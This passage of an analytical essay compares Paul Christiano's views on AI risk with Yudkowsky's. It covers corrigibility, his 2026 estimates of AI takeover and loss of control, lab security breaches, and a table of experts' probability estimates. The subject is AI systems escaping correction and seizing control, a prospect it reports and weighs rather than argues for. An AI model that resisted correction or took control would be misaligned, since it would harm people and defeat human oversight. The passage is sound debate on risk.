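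Christiano's other objections concern the science. He expects AI to improve gradually at research, so that it can speed up work on alignment before it is able to overpower people. People could use that work more easily because checking a proposed solution is usually much easier than finding one. He also thinks Yudkowsky infers too much from the failures of his own institute, MIRI, because society has put very little total effort into the problem. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or switch off an AI, and Christiano considers that weak evidence that nobody can. He concluded in 2022 that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

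*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes the objection that steady progress could still end in a jump. Developers might find it hard to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet much more capable than people, and a plan to have AI solve alignment depends on stopping there. This is a serious problem for Christiano's hopes, and recent progress has made it more urgent.

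Christiano has become much more worried. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 percent. In November he said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

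The main change was in what AI could do. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports the board member's view that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and that machine learning research could speed up similarly. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

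*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the board member as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival that had stolen its methods could race ahead. In his argument, this failure of ordinary care directly raises the risk of catastrophe because it takes away the option of stopping. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months and perhaps a year.

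Other people who take the danger seriously also give figures well below ninety percent, though for different events and periods:

| Who and when | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2024 | The "existential threat" from AI | More than 50 percent |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills everyone within ten years | More than 10 percent |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher, 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life for most readers within one year | Maybe 20 percent |
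| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50 percent |

Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton's figure and his remark that 10 percent over 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. Hubinger's and Shlegeris's estimates come from Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Several of these estimates cover only a few years, so the same people's figures for the whole future would be higher, and Christiano's could be much closer to Yudkowsky's than it was in 2022. The numbers are imprecise, but they show that someone can know the companies well, expect the worst from institutions and still not be nearly certain of disaster.

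Christiano has also estimated how much efforts to prevent a takeover could reduce the risk. In an interview that AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that much better preparation could cut a 10 percent risk to 5 percent. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22 percent with realistic efforts to avoid it and at perhaps 50 percent with no policy effort at all, though he found the second case hard to define. In both estimates, a large change in effort roughly halves or doubles the risk. If they are right, better conduct by AI companies and governments would reduce the risk a great deal, but poor conduct alone would not raise a moderate risk above 90 percent.
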